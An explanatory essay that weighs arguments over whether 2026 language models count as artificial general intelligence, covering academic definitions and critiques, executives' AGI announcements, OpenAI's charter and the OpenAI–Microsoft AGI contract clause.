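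Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treat generality and level of ability as separate scales. They compare the chatbots of 2023 with ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but unlike earlier machines, it could be programmed to do many kinds of calculation. Later computers were faster and easier to use but no more general. On this view, the chatbots were already general even though they invented court cases and got simple sums wrong.

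The essay's evidence is the range of topics, tasks, languages and kinds of input that a model can handle, and especially its ability to follow new instructions. For example, a model told that the made-up word "equiantonyms" means opposites with the same number of letters can offer "give" and "take", although no engineer planned for the task. In-context learning lets a model attempt anything that a user can describe, while a narrow program does only what its designers had in mind.

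Agüera y Arcas told Musser in 2026 that language is "AGI-complete", meaning that a system that masters it gains much broader abilities. Language doesn't work this way in people, since brain damage can destroy speech but leave the ability to do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas answers that LLMs don't cleanly separate language from reasoning, and that they can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

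The main claim of Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay is that models can competently do "pretty much any information task" that humans can do, if people can pose and answer the task in ordinary language and measure the result. Even if the claim is true, it leaves out physical and open-ended work, where people are still ahead.

In *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernie Davis replied that the claim was false even for language. The models of the time couldn't reliably multiply five-digit numbers or follow the rules of chess. Much of this is out of date, since models now settle open problems in mathematics. They also made an argument that doesn't depend on the state of the technology. Inventions often have uses that nobody planned, they wrote, and the World Wide Web, which began as a way to share scientific papers, isn't AGI just because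 people now shop on it. A defender could answer that people had to build the online shops, whereas a model given the definition of an equiantonym does the new task itself.

### The argument of February 2026

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, machine learning and linguistics, discussed the question for a year at the University of California San Diego. In February 2026 they concluded in *Nature* that current LLMs are AGI by reasonable standards. Writing for their university, Johnson describes the argument, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes much of it for philosophers.

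They start from a common informal definition, "a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and explain general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth means strong performance within them. They judge what is sufficient by comparing a system with clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which don't. Any exact line between the two would be arbitrary.

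Next, they remove requirements that people don't meet. General intelligence can't require perfection, because even specialists don't know everything in their own fields. It can't require universal mastery, since no individual can do every cognitive task, and an octopus can control its eight arms independently, which no human could do. A system doesn't have to work as people do, because the brain is only one possible design. It also doesn't have to surpass people, since a system that did would be a superintelligence.

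Then they turn to the evidence. Nobody looks inside other people's heads to check that they understand, they point out. People infer it from behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, and Chen and colleagues judge models in the same way. They sort the evidence into three tiers:

- Turing-test level: basic literacy and adequate conversation.
- Expert level: gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning.
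- Superhuman level: revolutionary scientific breakthroughs.

They judged that the leading models had reached the first two levels, and they didn't require the third because few people reach it. The evidence that models have reached the third level has grown since then, most clearly with the Navier–Stokes proof, although OpenAI's staff helped the agents find that proof.

Chen concludes that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too." Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous, considers this condition the important step, because Chen and colleagues set aside the view that nobody, including people, has general intelligence. That is not a problem under the 2007 definition, since Goertzel and Pennachin also took people as their example.

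The table gives their answers to six objections.

| Objection | Answer from Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| LLMs make things up | People also have false memories and biases, and often assert them confidently |
| They have no body | The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech |
| They have no model of the world | Having one requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances differed |
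| They know only words | Language is humanity's most powerful tool for capturing knowledge about reality |
| They need far more data than a child | A chess master who took ten years to reach a level is as good as one who took a year |
| They do nothing until someone asks | The Oracle of Delphi spoke only when people consulted it, and a system like that could still be intelligent |

The chess answer holds under the 2007 definition but fails under Chollet's account, which measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns.

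The answer about bodies is weaker. Daniel Story objects on Daily Nous that Chen and colleagues define AGI by the cognitive tasks that humans can do, then call it an "anthropocentric bias" to expect motor control, which is one of those tasks. They could reply that their definition requires only "almost all" of these tasks, but they would still need a reason to exclude this one. Hawking's case doesn't provide that reason because, like the case of the surgeon who loses the use of her hands, it shows only that a mind can do without a working body. A system that couldn't control a body even if it had one might still lack a cognitive ability.

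### What the Turing test result measures

The best-known result in the first tier comes from Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, two other researchers at the same university (this is not the Bergen of the *Nature* article). *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports 1,023 games in which an interrogator chatted with a person and a machine at once for up to five minutes, then judged which was human. Interrogators judged GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, to be the human in 185 of 254 games, or 73 per cent.

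In those games, the prompt told the model to play a nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who used slang, mostly answered in fewer than five words and didn't pretend to know much about the world. Without this character, GPT-4.5 won only 36 per cent of its games. So it did best when it hid much of what it could do. Interrogators mostly made small talk and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23 per cent and GPT-4o won 21 per cent, although GPT-4o was far more capable by almost any other measure.

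Jones and Bergen call the Turing test a test of "humanlikeness", not a direct test of intelligence. They don't think superficial tricks fully explain the result, because the model had to seem more human than a real person in each game it won. Even so, the model's 73 per cent win rate adds little to Chen and colleagues' case for AGI, because they also cite doctoral-level problems, which have correct answers whatever impression the system makes on a judge.

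### Whether imitation is enough

Before turning to the evidence, Feser (2026) argues in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* that a definition of intelligence based on tasks is too broad, because it can't distinguish intelligence from a good imitation. He compares it to defining "gold" as any yellowish metal, which would let a miner prove that pyrite was gold. Anyone who uses a task-based definition to show that models are intelligent, he argues, has assumed the answer. Feser, a philosopher, holds that intelligence consists of forming abstract concepts, joining them into propositions and reasoning from one proposition to another. He regards skill in mathematics or language as a result of intelligence rather than intelligence itself.

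Feser then argues that computers can only ever imitate intelligence. He compares them to stage magicians such as Penn and Teller, who may get better at seeming to do magic but will never do real magic, because their methods are ordinary. Similarly, a program responds to the physical form of symbols and not to their meaning, a distinction Feser takes from the philosopher John Searle. The letters of the word "love" usually go with the concept of love, so a program that tracks the letters will usually sound as if it grasped the concept. In his view, more data only makes the imitation more convincing.

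According to MIT's Poggio Lab, Agüera y Arcas argues in *What Is Intelligence?* (2025) that intelligence is prediction, whatever does the predicting, so LLMs have real intelligence. In their 2023 essay, he and Norvig called objections like Feser's "prescriptive" because such objections require a system to work in a certain way as well as pass a test. They wrote that if the test isn't good enough, people should improve it.

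For some tasks, imitating the task amounts to doing it. Once a computer has checked every line of a proof, the proof is valid whether or not its author understood it. A commenter on Feser's blog asked whether Feser thought there was any particular behaviour that computers would never manage. If there is none, Feser's objection concerns only what goes on inside the machine. Neither definition depends on that, since Goertzel and Pennachin define intelligence by what a system does, and Russell is concerned with competence.

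Salvaggio, a researcher on AI and the humanities, argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (2026) that engineers optimise LLMs to produce language that resembles a thoughtful person's, so it is circular to treat the resemblance as evidence of thought. This is a good objection to the Turing test but, as Salvaggio more or less concedes, a poor one to tests of programming ability, because we can check whether code runs, and a machine that behaves as if it can code is hard to distinguish from one that can. He is more worried about uses such as consoling a lonely person, who may need somebody's presence more than the right words.

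The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on both Daily Nous and Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour. He imagines an enormous look-up table that contains a good reply to every possible input. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. The usual answer is that no such table could exist, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^80 strings of 20 words, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin considers this irrelevant, because the example is meant to show that good answers don't guarantee intelligence.

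Chen and colleagues claim only that behaviour is evidence of intelligence. Maudlin accepts that, but adds that a judge should use everything else known about a system, including that engineers built it to produce such behaviour. The same rule also supports the case for LLMs, because a judge knows that an LLM has far too few weights to store a reply to every input, so it must work out many of its replies.

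Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, argues that the comparison with people is unfair because nobody fully understands how the human mind produces its behaviour. On this view, intelligence is the only available explanation for what people do, whereas the statistical prediction of tokens can explain what LLMs do. Vannacci would accept that a machine had AGI only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for what it did.

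But token prediction is how developers set most of the weights, and it explains little about what the finished network does when it solves a problem. Vannacci grants that the steps are hard to retrace, and Leon Bergen told Johnson that researchers "do not understand why we were successful". The proposed condition is also too strict, because people would fail it if neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour completely, yet they would be no less intelligent.

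### Reliability and originality

In 2026, Marcus and two Italian professors, Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, replied to Chen and colleagues in *Nature*, and Marcus published a longer version online. The longer version, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that test scores don't show flexibility in the real world, because developers train models on the tests or on similar material, and the models then do worse in situations that differ only slightly. Krakauer reports a similar distinction by Ilić and Gignac, who found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 language models but preferred to call what it measured "achievement", because the tests seemed to capture acquired knowledge more than the ability to reason about something new.

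The three also describe an experiment in which people and LLMs rated the reliability of news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as the people, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers. This is relevant to the 2007 definition because knowing when one doesn't know is part of self-understanding. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues published the experiment by 2025, so it can't show how the models of late 2026 would behave.

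Chen and colleagues answer that people make mistakes too. The critics' best response is that people's mistakes are easier to anticipate. One Daily Nous reader argued that a philosophy professor can say roughly where her knowledge runs out, and that her errors probably cluster there, whereas an LLM's errors are unpredictable. If a travel firm had an agent that often got visas wrong, it could have somebody check the visas. It would have more trouble with an agent that made half as many mistakes but could make them in any part of the job.

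Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, take a position between the two sides. They expect AI to combine superhuman ability with errors that hardly any person would make, and they think such errors alone don't show a lack of general intelligence. People have odd gaps too, such as being unable to calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads or detect electric fields in water. But they deny that a high score on one kind of test, such as an IQ test, shows broad ability. Like Russell, they reject any single scale of intelligence, which is a reason to list a system's strengths and weaknesses rather than give a yes or no answer on whether it is AGI.

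Recent results in mathematics have undercut the argument that language models can't be original. Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI's proofs for some of the problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, because the models had mostly recombined existing techniques and some of the problems were just obscure. A reader of Leiter Reports went further and argued that LLMs can only fill in between examples they have seen, so there was no reason to expect original proofs from them. Another reader replied that in a space with as many dimensions as language, almost every new input lies outside the examples. Within months, models had settled some of the most famous problems in mathematics. A critic can still say that the proofs recombine known techniques, but most proofs by people do too.

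Quattrociocchi and colleagues also cite an economist's estimate that AI would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years, and find such a modest effect hard to reconcile with general intelligence. Chen and colleagues regard profitability as a possible result of intelligence, not part of it. The estimate also dates from 2025, before agents could do much of the work they do now.

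### Who moved the goalposts

Defenders often complain that critics redefine intelligence whenever a machine meets the existing definition. Béchard, in *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, argues that people "constantly move the targets for AGI". Semafor's *AI keeps pushing intelligence boundaries* (2025) summarises his argument that someone from 1995 might have considered today's models superhuman, yet GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test "barely made the news". The complaint is older than LLMs. Chilson and Schwitzgebel recall that chess mastery seemed a peak of human intellect until machines achieved it.

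Critics, in turn, accuse proponents of weakening the definition of AGI. Marcus and Davis called Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 essay an "epic act of goal-post shifting", and they report that Shane Legg, who suggested the term AGI, also thought the essay had lowered the standard for AGI. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that commercial incentives have encouraged weaker definitions.

Changing a test is easier to justify than changing a definition, because a new definition changes the claim itself. A test stands in for an ability, so researchers are right to replace a test that a system can pass without having the ability. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig agree, and they warn that developers often tune models to the kinds of questions on professional exams.

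Both sides have changed the definition from its 2007 wording. Marcus and his co-authors treat reliability as one of the original standards, but Goertzel and Pennachin set no level of reliability. Legg and Hutter's formula averages over an agent's successes and failures, so an unreliable agent merely scores lower. But Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that the original idea included autonomy, which Chen and colleagues leave out.

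*Turing cycles* (2026), a short reply on a philosophy blog, objects that Chen and colleagues slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that makes people think of film robots such as C-3PO. A reader who accepts that a model is competent in many subjects may come away believing it is much more than that.

### How the argument fits the two definitions

Chen and colleagues argue convincingly that language models meet one clause of the 2007 definition, the ability to solve varied complex problems in varied contexts, and their case has become stronger since they wrote. The case that models meet the learning requirement is weaker. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's 2023 essay emphasises in-context learning, which satisfies only the weak reading of that requirement. Saved notes could satisfy the strong reading, but neither that essay nor the published accounts of Chen and colleagues' 2026 argument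 rely on them.

The San Diego scholars drop the other two clauses. They treat the lack of a sense of self as an objection to answer, whereas Goertzel and Pennachin required self-understanding. They also write that "intelligence does not require autonomy", and they accept that even coding agents typically act only when a user gives them a task. Will Conner, another commenter on Daily Nous, objects that they hardly argue for this claim, and he finds it quite plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in new situations and adapting to pursue them. The scholars' oracle only answers questions, so it would fail the 2007 definition. The best agents of late 2026 have a better claim than the oracle to meet the autonomy clause, but the evidence for that comes from their long tasks, not from the scholars' argument.

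Chen and colleagues reject the "every" in definitions like Russell's because no person could satisfy it. A novelist who can't do calculus and a mathematician who can't write dialogue both have general intelligence, so a standard that both fail can't be the standard for having it.

Russell could accept all of this because he is concerned with control, not with what people have in common. A single gap in a machine's abilities could decide whether people can control it, even though a person with a similar gap would still be generally intelligent. Norvig and Russell could therefore agree on exactly what language models can do and still disagree about whether they are AGI.

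## Company announcements that AGI has arrived

Chen and colleagues defined AGI before they concluded that language models meet the definition, so their critics knew what to dispute. Company leaders who announce AGI seldom define the term first, so listeners have to work out which definition and which system the speaker means, what evidence there is, and what the speaker gains or loses by making the claim.

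A claim is weaker evidence when the speaker gains from making it, though it may still be true. Suppose a traveller thinks there is an even chance that a hotel in Lisbon is good. A booking agent who earns commission recommends 95 per cent of good hotels and 90 per cent of bad ones. His recommendation raises the chance only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 per cent. A guidebook that recommends 80 per cent of good hotels and 20 per cent of bad ones would raise it to 80 per cent.

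### Jensen Huang, from March to September

In March 2026, podcast host Lex Fridman asked Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang when AGI would arrive, perhaps within five to 20 years, defining it as AI that could start a technology business and grow it until it was worth $1 billion. "I think it's now," Huang answered, according to Fortune (2026). "I think we've achieved AGI." He added that Fridman hadn't said the company must stay that valuable. R&D World reports that Huang had in mind an agent whose app goes viral for a while and then "kind of dies away", and that he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

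Building a billion-dollar company is a test that somebody could run, but a single success would prove little. If a million agents each launched an app and one took off, the winner might only have been lucky. The test is also narrower than the 2007 definition, because a system could make one popular app without solving varied problems in varied contexts. Huang's remark about Nvidia is more informative. People built Nvidia, so by his own estimate the agents available in March were far behind a large group of people at something very important. If Russell's "human capabilities" include what people can do together, those agents did not meet Russell's definition.

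According to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Earnings*, Huang said on Nvidia's earnings call on 26 August that AGI had already arrived "for many tasks" and that such milestones were "kind of senseless at this point". Eleven days later he announced on X that "AGI has arrived". The post, reproduced in The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, also mentions the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips that trained GPT-6 Astra and the four years from ChatGPT to Astra, congratulates OpenAI and ends with "400K GPUs coming online next".

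This time it was clear which system Huang meant, but he didn't define AGI, mention anything Astra could do, or repeat the billion-dollar test. Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that Astra could in theory build a billion-dollar company, but that this remains "a hypothetical" until somebody sees it happen.

Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. This criticism of the post is fair, but Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 do provide evidence about learning. The Mexican magazine Expansión reports that Marcus also thought Astra fell short of the conventional definitions, despite its progress in areas such as programming.

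Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial interest in declaring AGI. He does, since Nvidia sells the chips. On the August call he estimated that an agent needs 15 to 100 times as much computing power as a person using a model directly, so customers who believe in agents will want more chips. Nvidia's shares fell 2 per cent on the first trading day after the post, while shares in CoreWeave, a computing company that depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15 per cent. Even so, Huang would probably have praised Astra whether or not it was AGI, so his praise is weak evidence that it is.

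### Greg Brockman, from "70 to 80%" to "there"

In spring 2026, Brockman said he was "basically 70 to 80% there" on whether AI had reached AGI. R&D World reports that he expected AGI within a couple of years. He said it would still be "jagged" but able to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, which is the nearest he came to a definition. Like Russell's definition, this sets a minimum across a whole range of tasks, but the range is much smaller and excludes physical work.

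By September he had gone from giving a percentage to saying he thought AGI had arrived. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he said "I think we're there" to reporters at Astra's launch, but left readers to decide for themselves. He was vaguer in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, where he called AGI "almost this blurry thing" and said that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". The AGI Society quotes him as saying "For me personally, I do think we're there" and links to this interview, but the transcript doesn't contain those words, which are close to what he told reporters.

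Brockman told Stratechery that computer use had "really crossed the threshold for me". Earlier models needed a purpose-built connection to each program, whereas a model that can read a screen and use a mouse and keyboard can work with almost any software. That is a substantial advance in the ability he had emphasised in the spring. But Astra's scores on computer and office work are hard to reconcile with "almost any" task unless people would score nearly as badly on the same tests.

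The interviewer suggested that AGI might require a model that keeps learning. Brockman thought it was a minor detail whether the memory is in the weights or in notes, as long as the system learns from its user and adapts. He said that notes had gone "unreasonably far". On this view, saved notes count as learning, and under that reading today's agents satisfy the learning clause of the 2007 definition.

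His colleagues gave other answers. Huxiu reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told *Time* about a week before the launch that the company wasn't quite at AGI, but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would call AGI. At about the same time, Mark Chen, its chief research officer, said it had come 80 per cent of the way. Altman has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). The three executives may have agreed about what Astra could do and differed only about the threshold for AGI, but none of them defined that threshold precisely enough for outsiders to tell. The industry still disagreed after the launch. In November, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind was still estimating the chance that AGI would arrive by 2028.

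### OpenAI's written definition

OpenAI's 2018 charter, which the company still publishes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The table compares this definition with the two main ones.

| OpenAI's charter | 2007 definition | Russell's definition |
|---|---|---|
| "Highly autonomous" | A reasonable degree of self-control is enough | Not in the sentence itself, though Russell's other texts require autonomy |
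| "Outperform humans" | No comparison with humans | Matching humans is enough |
| "Most" | A variety of complex problems | Every relevant dimension |
| "Economically valuable work" | Complex problems, paid or unpaid | Any relevant ability, paid or unpaid |
| Nothing on self-understanding | Requires a reasonable degree | Relevant, because it helps a system succeed |
| Nothing on learning | Requires learning to solve new problems | Covers learning, because people can learn |

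The charter's definition includes some machines that the others exclude, and excludes some that they include. A machine that exactly equalled people at everything would meet Russell's definition but not the charter's, which requires a machine to outperform people. A machine that outperformed people at 60 per cent of paid work, but learned nothing from doing it, would meet only the charter's definition. The robot as clever as a crow would meet only the 2007 definition.

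To apply "most", a judge has to decide how to add up different kinds of work. Suppose that office work accounts for 55 per cent of an economy's wages but only 40 per cent of its working hours. A system that outperformed people at all office work and nothing else would pass if the judge counted wages and fail if the judge counted hours. If such a system made office work cheap, office work's share of wages would probably fall, and the system might then stop meeting the definition.

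Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the phrase "economically valuable" contains a value judgement. What counts depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and the phrase favours productivity over care or ethical judgement. A daughter who looks after her father does no economically valuable work in this sense, but a nurse hired to do the same does. OpenAI has also described AGI as AI systems "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, smarter at what, and with which tools.

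Astra's launch offered little evidence that it met the charter's definition. The blog Tech Trenches points out that the launch materials left out OpenAI's own test of economic work. Other results also count against Astra meeting the definition. It scored lower than its predecessor on the benchmark of 44 occupations, and OpenAI's agents often fail at research tasks, even though the company has every reason to make them good at that work.

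Halperin looks for the answer in financial markets. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so lenders can charge more, and real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise when investors expect faster growth. By his rule of thumb, each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates. If AI were about to raise growth to 10 per cent a year, as some company leaders have suggested it might, real rates would be near 10 per cent. Real rates have risen by three or four points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of that to spending on AI infrastructure. But they hardly moved when Astra was released. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US government bond yields fell by more than a tenth of a point, on average, around major model releases.

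Investors can be wrong, and they may expect businesses to adopt AI slowly even if it could already do the work. Market prices are still useful evidence about whether AI meets the charter's definition, because investors lose money when they misjudge growth. Prices have no bearing on the 2007 definition, which a system could meet without adding anything to economic growth.

### When the word had a price

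For almost seven years, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft had a clause about what would happen if OpenAI reached AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes the July 2019 announcement of Microsoft's investment, in which OpenAI said it would license "some of our pre-AGI technologies". This implied that the deal would not cover AGI. OpenAI's non-profit board would decide when the company had reached AGI. VentureBeat reports that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not apply to any such system. Huxiu describes the clause as insurance for OpenAI's promise to benefit all of humanity, because it would prevent one company from owning AGI.

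This gave OpenAI's board great power over Microsoft, its largest investor, because a vote on a vaguely defined term could cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable product. The Information reported in December 2024 that the companies had since agreed, in 2023, that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are far easier to check than intelligence, but they are a poor measure of it. A company could make $100 billion from software that only chose advertisements, and a laboratory could build a true AGI and make nothing by giving it away.

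Microsoft (2025) announced new terms on 28 October of that year. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 whatever the panel found, and would include models made after AGI. But several things still depended on AGI:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
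- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would keep its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to software developers until AGI.

OpenAI and Microsoft didn't publish a definition of AGI for the panel to apply, the panel's criteria or the names of its members, as The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* points out. Leaders of both companies had recently dismissed the term in public. In February 2026 the companies said jointly that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it has been achieved were unchanged.

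OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote the agreement two months later. Under the new terms, which OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) each published on 27 April, OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", at the same percentage but with a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032 but loses exclusivity, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider. Willison concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied. According to Tech Trenches, Brockman confirmed this at the Astra briefing, saying there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report that Siegler quotes.

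Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI earns $50 billion a year and pays Microsoft 10 per cent of it. Under the terms of October 2025, these payments of $5 billion a year would have ended if a panel had verified AGI. Microsoft would have had good reason to contest a weak claim, and OpenAI would have needed evidence that could withstand the challenge. Since April, declaring AGI has had no effect on payments, and Microsoft has no contractual reason to dispute a declaration.

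Tech Trenches counts 129 days from the new agreement to "Welcome to the AGI era" and thinks money explains the change. Huxiu lays out the same sequence but declines to infer a motive, because companies drop contract terms for many commercial reasons. Huxiu is right to be cautious. The change also removed OpenAI's strongest financial reason to declare AGI, since a declaration would no longer let it escape the payments. Brockman's statement in September therefore wasn't a manoeuvre against Microsoft, but he also risked almost nothing by making it, so it is weaker evidence than a formal declaration to the panel would have been.

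OpenAI seems to be relying less on the term "AGI". Altman published new principles for the company in April, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes them as focusing more on the present and less on a future AGI than the 2018 charter did.

### The AGI Society's comparison

The AGI Society, which grew out of the research community that Goertzel helped to found, responded to Huang and Brockman on 10 September. Since neither man had named a test, it gathered tests that researchers had proposed over the decades and compared them with what was publicly known about GPT-6 Astra. It found that "There is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI", and said this problem long predated current models.

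The proposals differ because they are based on different ideas of AGI. The Lovelace Test requires a system to originate something that its designers can't explain from how they built it, which is close to the creative spark that Goertzel finds lacking in Astra. AI researcher Nils Nilsson's employment test, which measures machines by the human jobs they can do, is closer to OpenAI's charter. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe's Anytime Universal Intelligence Test measures how well a system adapts to automatically generated environments, much as Legg and Hutter's formula would.

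The Society's table gives no result for Astra itself on the Turing test or the Lovelace Test, only evidence from earlier GPT models. A newer model may not be able to do everything its predecessors did, and Astra was worse than GPT-5.6 Sol at customer support. Crediting Astra with an older model's result is the same mistake as crediting it with the Navier–Stokes proof.

The main gap the Society found is that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The headline results it lists, in advanced mathematics, computer use, unfamiliar games and specialist knowledge, are evidence that Astra meets the 2007 definition's clause about varied problems, and the game results are also evidence that it meets the clause about learning. They provide much less evidence about self-understanding or skills that last for months.

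The Society also lists established measures outside text, in video games, robotics, scientific discovery and driving. In driving, Waymo publishes research that compares the crash rates of its driverless taxis with those of human drivers. This tests a single ability under real conditions, and Russell's definition requires a favourable result of this kind for every relevant dimension. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would eat his hat if people couldn't find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Under Russell's definition, one such thing would be enough to disqualify Astra if it mattered to somebody's objectives.

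### The Marcus–Brundage tasks

In his reply to Huang, Marcus referred to the ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024. The tasks include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, laughing at the right moments in a film and mastering a new video game within hours.

Roytburg presents the list as a way to make the standard of a well-educated adult concrete, but the tasks vary greatly in difficulty. Almost everyone can laugh at the right moments, many people can master a game in an afternoon, and very few could write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar. Forrester, a market research firm, objects that several of the ten tasks look more like tests of superintelligence than of AGI. It adds that Marcus had already helped to develop a different definition in *A Definition of AGI*, and accuses independent critics of raising their standard for AGI.

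The objection has some force. If three of the tasks require rare talent, an ordinary graduate can pass at most seven, one short of the eight that Marcus and Brundage asked for. But they offered eight successes as strong evidence of generality, not as a minimum requirement, so a system that passed only seven might still be general. An evaluator could calibrate the test by giving the same tasks to a sample of graduates.
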